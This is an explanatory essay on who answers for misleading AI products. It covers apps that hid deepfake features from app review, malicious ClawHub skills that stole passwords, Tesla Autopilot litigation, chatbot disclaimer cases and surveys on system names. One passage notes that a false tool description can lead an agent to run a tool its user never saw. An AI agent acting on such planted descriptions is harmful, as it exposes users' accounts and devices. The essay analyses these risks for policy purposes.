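In autumn 2026 the research group AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED exposed developers who had evaded app review with apps that appeared to offer language lessons, workout coaching or pet portraits. The researcher Paul Bouchaud, quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), explained that a newly installed app sent a server details such as the user's location and language. The server's response determined whether the app showed its innocent version or one that made explicit images. Users who arrived through a matching advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to get the explicit version.

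*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that AI Forensics traced 444 linked app records. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were still in Apple's store. Apple said the apps had followed its rules at review and the developers had later changed the web content they loaded. Apple removed 19 of the apps, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) also reports. Google had already removed most of the apps on Google Play before WIRED asked about them.

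Apple had tightened its guidelines on 16 October, about two weeks before WIRED published. A new rule, 2.5.19, restates the ban on hidden features, and another rule now names "AI content creation apps" among those that must filter and remove abusive images. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, points out that Apple described most of this as long-standing policy. Tsai, a software developer, argues that new wording can't solve the problem because App Review can't stop an app that changes after approval. Apple replies that in the previous year it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those figures don't measure how many deceptive apps got through.

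AI apps from honest developers can also change after approval, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The model usually runs on a server, so a developer can replace it without submitting a new version of the app to the store. Apple requires developers to describe significant changes in an app's "What's New" notes, but users see those notes only when the app has a new version.

Aquino calls AI features "less predictable" and says that Google repeatedly tests apps after approval for safeguards against non-consensual sexual images. Repeated testing could also catch other mismatches between an app and its store page, though Google has not promised to do this.

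### How much can a store be expected to test?

Stores can reasonably object that no reviewer can test everything a chatbot might do. If an app gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a reviewer who tries 100 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing such an answer. To estimate how often the app is wrong about medicine or tax law, the reviewer would also need to know the right answers.

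But the failures in the 2026 tests were not this rare. If an app misbehaves on one relevant prompt in ten, 100 attempts will almost certainly reveal it, and some of these apps complied with the first short request. A small nonprofit found the failures using only free features. The companies could also start with the most popular apps. The 64 apps in the January report had a total of 705 million downloads, an average of 11 million each, so a few hours of testing per app would have been little work for the number of people it protected.

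The stores also argue, in effect, that developers know their own products. Google's policy makes developers responsible for what their AI generates, and Apple's guidelines hold them responsible for everything in their apps, including parts supplied by other companies. This is sensible when the developer trained the model, but less convincing when the model comes from another company. The Tokyo developer of "Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat" used xAI's Grok to make images and told the researchers that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". The developer tightened the app's filters, raised its rating from 16+ to 18+ and renamed it "Chat AI - Simple AI". The new rating is more accurate, but parents can learn less about the app from its new name.

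Liability for every inaccurate description would probably hurt small developers most. A store facing lawsuits over any false sentence would demand insurance, test reports or a well-known company name, and a student developer might have none of these. Such liability would also give Apple and Google more power over rivals, since both offer AI assistants. A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. The stores could test apps before granting a child-friendly rating, retest the popular ones, and be liable for a false listing only if they leave it up after someone shows them evidence that it is false.

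### Age checks and lawsuits

American states have so far concentrated on the age of the user. Texas's SB 2420 requires app stores to establish users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in it. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to start, but a later ruling lifted the injunction. Apple has applied the law to new accounts in Texas since 4 June 2026. Utah and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. California's law, which as passed would start in January 2027, instead has the operating system ask for a user's age at set-up and pass an age range to apps.

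These laws make accurate ratings more important but do little to improve their accuracy. If a parent approves DreamFace because it is rated 9+, the age check has worked, but the child still gets an app that its developer misdescribed. The Texas law could help with updates, because it requires parents to consent again when an app changes significantly. However, the developer decides which changes are significant and may not count swapping one model for another.

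American law makes it difficult to hold an app store liable for an AI app. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over its failure to keep a fake cryptocurrency wallet out of its store. The protection did not cover claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, so a store may face more legal risk from advertising its review process than from reviewing apps poorly.

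In the best-known lawsuit over a companion app, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged, among other things, that the app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until mid-2024. Google was also a defendant, but for its alleged role in developing the technology rather than for running a store, so the case did not test app stores' liability. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

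EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general in May to take legal action against Apple and Google over apps that digitally undress people. Such a case would probably concern abusive images and the money the stores made from them. It is much harder to say whether a store should be held responsible for a listing that merely exaggerates how well an AI tutor can do algebra, and no American court appears to have decided that question.

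### Extensions and agents

People increasingly add AI tools inside other AI products, where the tools may have no store page of their own. Apple makes the developer of an app responsible for any chatbots and plug-ins offered within it. The developer must also provide an index of them and let users identify those that exceed the app's age rating. This leaves the work of listing and reviewing the tools to a company that may have far fewer reviewers than Apple.

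OpenAI opened a store for custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in January 2024. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), David Rodriguez and colleagues used an automated system to test 782 romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs against OpenAI's policies. They found signs of violations in 58.7%. Much of the problem came from the underlying model rather than from what the GPTs' creators had added, so stricter checks of creators' descriptions would have missed it.

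Tools for agents can do more damage because agents act on a user's computer or accounts. ClawHub is a public directory of "skills", add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In early 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and came with instructions to install extra software that stole users' passwords. At the time, almost anyone could publish a skill without prior review.

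Apple is moving in this direction with more control. Its developer preview lets any app offer actions through Siri AI, so people can book a table or place an order by asking. Apple expects to accept such apps in its store in spring 2027 and has promised details of its usage policies later. Someone who uses an app this way may never open its store page. An agent often chooses a tool by reading its description, so a false description can lead it to run a tool its user has never looked at.

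## The warned user: manuals, disclaimers and shared fault

Most people who use an AI system have had some warning about it. Before Tesla drivers can use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, they must agree on the car's screen to pay close attention. ChatGPT users see a notice that it can make mistakes. Many people think a user who ignores a clear warning should be held responsible for the result, even if the maker could have explained the system better.

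An adult who buys a chainsaw knows it can maim them, and few people would expect the maker to pay if the buyer got hurt using it while looking at their phone. A driver is also usually the only person who can brake in the last few seconds before a crash. If makers have to pay for users' carelessness, users have less reason to be careful, and careful customers share the cost through higher prices.

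In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that adding Autopilot, a feature that can make most drivers safer, should not oblige Tesla to give a longer warning. If Tesla had sold the same car without Autopilot, they say, nobody would expect it to warn drivers against running a stop sign while searching for a phone. They also argue that warnings about obvious dangers lead people to ignore warnings altogether.

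The point about motives is weaker for cars than for many products, because careless drivers already risk their own lives. The bigger difficulty is that drivers can accept a risk for themselves but not for others on the road, such as pedestrians, who have never seen the manual or agreed to anything. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the leading case on these questions, the victims were two people standing beside a parked car.

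### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, believing that its driving package would help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April he was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, a few miles from home. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

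The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It did not brake or sound an alarm for them.

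McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he had to stay in control and that the car would not stop for stop signs.

But McGee thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He had never read the manual, where Tesla warned that the cruise control might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. Tesla's Dutch quiz, which asks drivers whether they are responsible, would not have caught this mistake, because McGee knew who was responsible but was wrong about what the car would do.

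Tesla also had signs that McGee was misusing the system. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut him out of Autopilot for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use.

### How a failure-to-warn claim works

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming among other things that the car's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn McGee properly. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in its favour without a trial. In her order of June 2025, Bloom examined Florida's law on warnings, which is similar to that of many other states.

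A court first decides whether the maker had a duty to warn. Makers have no such duty when the danger is obvious or the user already knows about it. Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous to take their eyes off the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. A jury could find that this danger was not obvious, partly because of Autopilot's name and partly because of Elon Musk's claims about the system's safety.

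Musk's claims counted here even without evidence that McGee had heard them, because the test for an obvious danger is what an ordinary person would think. So the more a company praises its system, the less obvious the system's dangers become, and the more dangers it has to warn users about.

McGee's knowledge did not settle the matter either. Bloom wrote that a jury might compare McGee to a ship's captain, who answers for the voyage but trusts the first mate to steer safely.

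If there was a duty to warn, the warning had to be accurate, clear and unambiguous, and had to convey how serious the danger was. Tesla told McGee on the car's screen to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not that someone might die if he didn't. Bloom therefore considered these messages closer to instructions than to warnings. The manual did mention serious injury and death, and its wording appeared clear, but McGee never looked at it.

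The injured person must also show that the poor warning caused the harm. A claim usually fails if the user never read the warning, because better wording would have made no difference. But Florida courts make an exception if the maker's choices kept the user from reading it. Tesla supplied the manual only in electronic form, and the victims' expert, Mary Cummings, testified that drivers would have trouble finding the warnings on the touchscreen. Judge Bloom left this question to the jury.

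After the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that anyone could open the manual at the touch of a button, and that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. A paper copy therefore seems unlikely to have prevented this crash. The exception may matter more for other AI products. A maker can less easily rely on a user's failure to read about a system's limits if it put them behind several menus than if it showed them at first use.

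### How the jury divided the blame

Tesla blamed McGee alone, calling him "reckless in the extreme". It pointed out that he had received one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the crash. But by the court's timeline, the only alert in the last 66 seconds was a visual one 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off.

Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla could have programmed the car to enforce the limits in its manual, which told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. Instead, the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera, although it lacked other features that the victims' experts wanted. A maker that knows where drivers shouldn't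 use its system, and can program the car to prevent it, has a weak excuse for relying only on a warning in the manual.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Under comparative fault, a court divides compensation by each party's share of the blame, and in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company. The court did not divide these.

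| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Going to trial has so far cost the company about four times as much.

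If McGee had been injured himself, his share of the blame would have limited him to recovering at most 33% of his losses under Florida's rules at the time. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred anyone who is more than half to blame from recovering anything, while California still lets them recover the share of their losses that wasn't their fault. A warning therefore protects a maker much better against claims by the driver who ignored it than against claims by the people that driver hits.

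### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or reduce the award. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

Much of the dispute is about the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla applies the cap to the $42.6 million in compensation it owes, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. Applied to the full compensation of $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. The driver's share of the blame may therefore affect both the compensation the maker owes and the punitive damages a court can impose.

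The Washington Legal Foundation wants the punitive damages against Tesla reversed and stresses that the jury put most of the blame on the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

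Tesla has a strong precedent against punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), where a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. If the Eleventh Circuit follows that decision, Tesla's warnings could save it more than four fifths of the total damages, even if they don't help it avoid liability. The Eleventh Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

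### Earlier wins and later settlements

Before *Benavides*, blaming the driver had worked well for Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Tesla had swerved into a kerb on Autopilot, and jurors said afterwards that the company had clearly warned drivers. Tesla also won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs in both cases had been inside the Tesla or represented someone who had, and *Benavides* was the first case in which the victims were outside it.

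Tesla has since avoided at least one more jury trial. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph on a California motorway, about 12 minutes after he had engaged Autopilot. His family claimed in their lawsuit that he thought he no longer needed to drive. Tesla answered that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial, but Tesla settled it confidentially in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

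The settlement suggests that Tesla did not want to rely on its warnings before another jury, even against a driver's family. It is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided, because companies also settle to avoid publicity, and Musk's statements would have been central to the trial.

### Can small print correct a headline?

American consumer law gives small print a limited role. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, similarly held in *Williams v. Gerber* (2008) that parents should not have to check the ingredients on the side of a box of toddler snacks to discover that the front, which showed pictures of fruit, had misled them.

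The same court gave small print more weight in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), about a shampoo labelled "Nature Fusion". It reasoned that those words were ambiguous, so a shopper unsure of their meaning could read the back of the bottle. On this approach, small print can explain an ambiguous claim but can't reverse a false one. It might therefore be enough to defend "Autopilot", which the judge in California's DMV case found ambiguous, but not "Full Self-Driving", which the judge found false.

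Even when a product name is ambiguous, a manual is a poor substitute for a back label, because a shopper can read the label on a bottle before paying, while most drivers get the manual with the car.

The context of its marketing claims has helped Tesla more against investors. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company in a lawsuit over how it marketed autonomous driving, noting that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The judges read Musk as claiming that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it. An investor has time to read the statements together before buying shares, but a driver has to remember the qualification while driving.

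### What a chatbot's disclaimer is worth

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court gave considerable weight to a chatbot maker's disclaimers. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon found that the story was false.

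Walters had never accepted OpenAI's warnings, just as the victims in *Benavides* had never accepted Tesla's. The warnings still protected OpenAI, because a false statement damages someone's reputation only if readers believe it. A warning to a driver doesn't protect a pedestrian if the driver misunderstands it. Riehl was also unusually well placed to check the chatbot's answer, because he had other documents about the lawsuit. The ruling is less help to a company whose chatbot gives a plausible wrong answer to someone who can't check it.

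Users with professional duties get less sympathy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The argument that warned users bear responsibility is strongest here, because checking whether a case exists is part of a lawyer's job and takes a few minutes.

A business that puts a chatbot on its own website has a harder time blaming the user. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although another page on the airline's site stated the opposite. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that he had no reason to trust one part of the site over another, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

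Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI might have tested how much a disclaimer should count when the user is much more vulnerable, in this case a 14-year-old. The app told people that everything its characters said was made up. The company settled with Garcia, so no jury decided the question.

### Why buyers struggle to sue together

Misleading explanations can also cost people money without injuring anyone. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Judge Rita Lin's decision to let Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group over its claim about self-driving hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying.

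The buyers had argued that the evidence supported the inference that the whole group had seen the claim, according to Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims* (2026). After the ruling, their lawyers said the judges had not fully appreciated how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending.

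The decision matters because few of these buyers can afford to sue alone. Thomas LoSavio, who brought the case, had paid $8,000 for the features, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Taking Tesla to a full trial would cost far more. California's small claims court hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500, but a win there doesn't help other buyers.

Because Tesla sells directly to customers, its buyers had a better chance than most of showing that they had all seen the same information. This would be much harder to show for people who asked a chatbot about its own abilities and each got a different answer.

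Claims on a compulsory set-up screen are easier to challenge than those made by salespeople or on social media, because every user sees the same words and the maker's records can show when they saw them. Makers may therefore have a reason to keep these screens cautious and make their bolder claims elsewhere. Regulators can still act against those bolder claims, since they usually don't have to prove what each customer saw.

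### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a car or as an app, though it exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

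Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, including its instructions, and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. An exaggerated product name could therefore help prove a defect by raising the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings are less able to lower that level, since EU legislators state in the directive's introduction that warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

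Makers can't exclude this liability in their terms and conditions. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party was. Under that rule, a company in Tesla's position would owe the pedestrians full compensation and would have to recover the driver's share from the driver. The sums would probably be much smaller than in Florida, because European courts rarely award punitive damages and usually award less for injuries.

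If the maker is outside the EU, the directive also lets an injured person claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can claim from the company that stores and ships the product. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

The same applies to an online platform if an average consumer would think the platform itself, or a trader it controls, was supplying the product. An app store could fall under this rule if its page gives that impression and the store can't name the developer's representative. Most stores should be able to avoid liability by keeping good records, so the rule gives them more reason to identify their developers than to check the developers' claims.

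A maker that still controls the software after the sale can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover money wasted on a feature that never arrived, so it would not help someone in LoSavio's position.

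It is less clear whether product liability law covers wrong advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still doesn't count information as a product, but it does count software. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the directive's wording would allow its maker to argue that the answer was only information, and the injured user to argue that software which produces such answers is defective.

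## Do names and sales messages change what people believe and do?

The judges in California's case against Tesla and in *Benavides* both thought the name "Autopilot" could affect what drivers expect of a car. IIHS drew the same conclusion from a survey. Tesla answered that owners understand the system better than people who have only heard its name, because owners get instructions and use it.

Both could be right, since a name might mislead someone unfamiliar with the car but lose its influence after they have owned it for a year. Testing this requires evidence about both newcomers and owners, and ideally an experiment in which only the name changes.

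### Five names over the telephone

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 IIHS telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the five, picked at random. They gave each system's name, but not its maker or any explanation of how it worked, and asked whether certain activities would be safe while it was on.

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The share was 33% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise, according to InsideEVs, and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. For BMW's Driving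 Assistant Plus, it was no higher than 33%. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of drivers who thought each of the other activities in the survey was safe, including texting and reading a book. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

About 800 people answered for each name, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between two names. Each person heard a name chosen at random, so differences between the groups can't easily explain the result.

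But the drivers may have been reacting to more than the name. Many had presumably heard of Autopilot from the news or from Elon Musk, while few would have known Traffic Jam Assist. Even if a new name had brought drivers' beliefs about Autopilot into line with their beliefs about the other systems, between a fifth and a third would still have thought hands-off driving was safe.

Super Cruise is unusual because Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving on certain roads. The 27% who thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel were closer to the truth than the rest, so a name can also lead people to underestimate a system.

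Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot’s capabilities; Tesla disagrees* reports Tesla's reply. The company said the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" and that owners get clear guidance and instructions in the car. It added that if IIHS opposed the name Autopilot, it was presumably "equally opposed to the name automobile". The comparison is a weak one, because nobody today concludes from the word "automobile" that a car needs no driver. But Tesla's main objection is fair, because few of the drivers surveyed had driven a car with a Level 2 system. Their answers are good evidence of what shoppers might think when they first hear a name, but not of what owners think while driving.

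### What regular users believed

IIHS next surveyed 604 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist or Autopilot, about 200 for each system, between January and November 2021. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, asked these drivers whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself while they did not watch the road. The table compares their answers with those from the telephone survey.

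| System | Told only the name: hands-off driving is safe | Regular users: a few seconds hands-off is safe | Regular users: comfortable not watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 47% | 42% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 74% | 53% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 26% | 12% |

The Autopilot figures weaken Tesla's argument. Most of these users had owned their cars for more than two years, so they had had plenty of time to see Tesla's instructions. Almost half said the car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly. Yet 42% were comfortable not watching the road, and users as a group were about as likely to think hands-off driving was safe as people who had only heard the name. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the match may be partly luck, but I see no sign in these figures that owning the car corrects the mistake.

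The Super Cruise figures are equally hard for critics of product names to explain. Few people unfamiliar with the system thought "Super Cruise" meant they could let go of the wheel, yet its users were the most likely to feel comfortable looking away from the road. Their lead barely exceeds the margin of error against Autopilot users but is very large against ProPILOT Assist users. If names largely determined what regular users believed, Super Cruise users should have been among the more careful drivers.

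The same pattern appears in what users said they did. Among Super Cruise users, 49% texted at least sometimes with the system on and 14% with it off. The figures were 44% and 18% for Autopilot users, and 19% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist users.

### Why Super Cruise users were so confident

The most obvious explanation is the design, because drivers who may take their hands off the wheel can use them to hold a phone. Super Cruise has a camera that monitors drivers, but 54% of its users said they sometimes looked away for more than a few seconds while using it.

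Drivers have more to do with ProPILOT Assist because they must keep their hands on the wheel and can steer without switching it off. IIHS reported in 2024 that drivers were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations if they were used to systems that switch off when the driver steers. Researchers had not assigned most of these drivers their cars, so the drivers' habits may partly reflect which cars they chose.

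Super Cruise's television commercials also sent a much stronger sales message than the name gave people interviewed by telephone. IIHS described commercials in which drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song.

Super Cruise and Autopilot users also differed in where they felt comfortable looking away. Among the comfortable Super Cruise users, 95% named free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads, and only 13% named major roads with traffic lights. Among the comfortable Autopilot users, 51% named roads with traffic lights. This means about 7% of all Super Cruise users and 21% of all Autopilot users felt comfortable looking away on roads with traffic lights. Because Super Cruise worked only on mapped highways, its users had less chance to become overconfident elsewhere. The headline figure of 53% therefore makes Autopilot look better than it should.

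The survey has weaknesses that affect the comparison. It left out owners who never or almost never used their systems, some of whom may have stopped because they distrusted the technology. Most Super Cruise users answered by telephone, while two thirds of Autopilot users answered online. Six per cent of Tesla drivers said they at least sometimes slept at the wheel with Autopilot switched off, which is hard to believe and suggests that some people clicked through the questions carelessly. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the systems from differences between the people who bought them.

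### One car under two names

An experiment can avoid that last problem by putting similar people in the same car. Singer and Jenness (2020) did this in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They put 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system in a Cadillac with Super Cruise and covered the logos. They called the system either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive", invented names that had no reputation, unlike "Autopilot" in the telephone survey.

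Each driver first received training from a booklet, a video or a live demonstration. The DriveAssist training stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive training stressed what the system could do and how much work it would save. Both versions contained the important safety information and nothing false.

The difference was in the presentation. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the one in the AutonoDrive booklet showed a driver smiling, with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic until the section on limitations, then read it quickly in a flat voice.

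After training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times, but they disagreed much more about what the car could do. The researchers described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the road. The AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight cases that the system would avoid the crash by itself, although in most cases it probably wouldn't. This group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving.

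The drivers then used the system for about half an hour on a motorway in Maryland, and most of the results were in the same direction.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
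| Took more than five seconds to respond when the system gave back control | 6% | 23% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not react to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |

The hand and foot figures show greater confidence but not misuse, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving. The slow responses would matter more for safety, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers tested for a difference using a four-second limit, and one as large as they saw would appear about 22 times in 100 by chance alone. They could include only 76 drivers. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened some of the longest delays. The experiment was too small to show whether the AutonoDrive message slowed drivers' responses.

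The drivers who had seen a live demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, a statistically significant difference. Watching an expert drive comfortably with no hands may have reassured them too much. This is a reason to be careful with the kind of test ride Elon Musk ordered for Tesla customers, though the slow drivers may also have been waiting for the researcher to speak.

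A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness summarise, offers stronger evidence on behaviour. It used a Level 3 system, so drivers were allowed to look away. Drivers whose introduction to the system encouraged trust looked away for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than those whose introduction discouraged it.

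In the Maryland experiment, the two groups' beliefs about collisions were closer after the drive, differing significantly in only three of the eight situations. This was because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, while the AutonoDrive group had barely changed. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%. Half an hour of driving without serious trouble had weakened the effect of their more careful training.

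### What the experiment can't separate

Every AutonoDrive driver got both the bolder name and the enthusiastic training, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Two more groups would have shown this, one with the name "AutonoDrive" and the cautious training, and one with the name "DriveAssist" and the enthusiastic training. If the first group had behaved like the original DriveAssist drivers, the name would have mattered little.

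In the AutonoDrive group, 42% of drivers said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system, so noticing that a name is exaggerated may not fully protect people from its influence. But the researchers compared whole groups, so the drivers who noticed the exaggeration may have been the ones with accurate beliefs.

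Earlier studies isolated the effect of the name better, but they measured only opinions. Singer and Jenness cite a survey by Nees (2018), in which people associated "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than other Level 2 brand names. They also cite Abraham, Seppelt, Reimer and Mehler (2017), who found that names affected how people expected the driver and the system to share responsibility. None of these studies varied only the name and then observed how people drove.

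### What the word "Supervised" adds

Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving" in California by adding "(Supervised)". A British survey gives some idea of how much that word helps. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 for the Department for Transport in March 2025, and *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the results.

| Answer | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
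|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12% | 4% |
| Some attention needed | 32% | 39% |
| Full attention needed (correct) | 33% | 36% |
| Don't know | 23% | 21% |
| Driver may take hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| Driver may use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |

The word "supervised" cut the share of people who gave the most dangerous answer, "no attention", from 12% to 4%. But with each name, 44% were wrong about how much attention was needed, because most of the change was from "no attention" to "some attention". The survey defined "some attention" as being ready to take over in some situations, which is closer to Level 3. People could understandably read "supervised" this way, since a manager supervises employees without watching them every second, and drivers can't tell from the word how closely to watch the road.

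Everyone in the survey answered questions about both names, so the contrast may have made people notice the extra word. Someone who sees only the longer name might pay less attention to that word. The survey also can't show how drivers would behave. Still, it supports a middle view of the California settlement, that "Supervised" removes some of the worst misunderstandings but leaves most of the rest.

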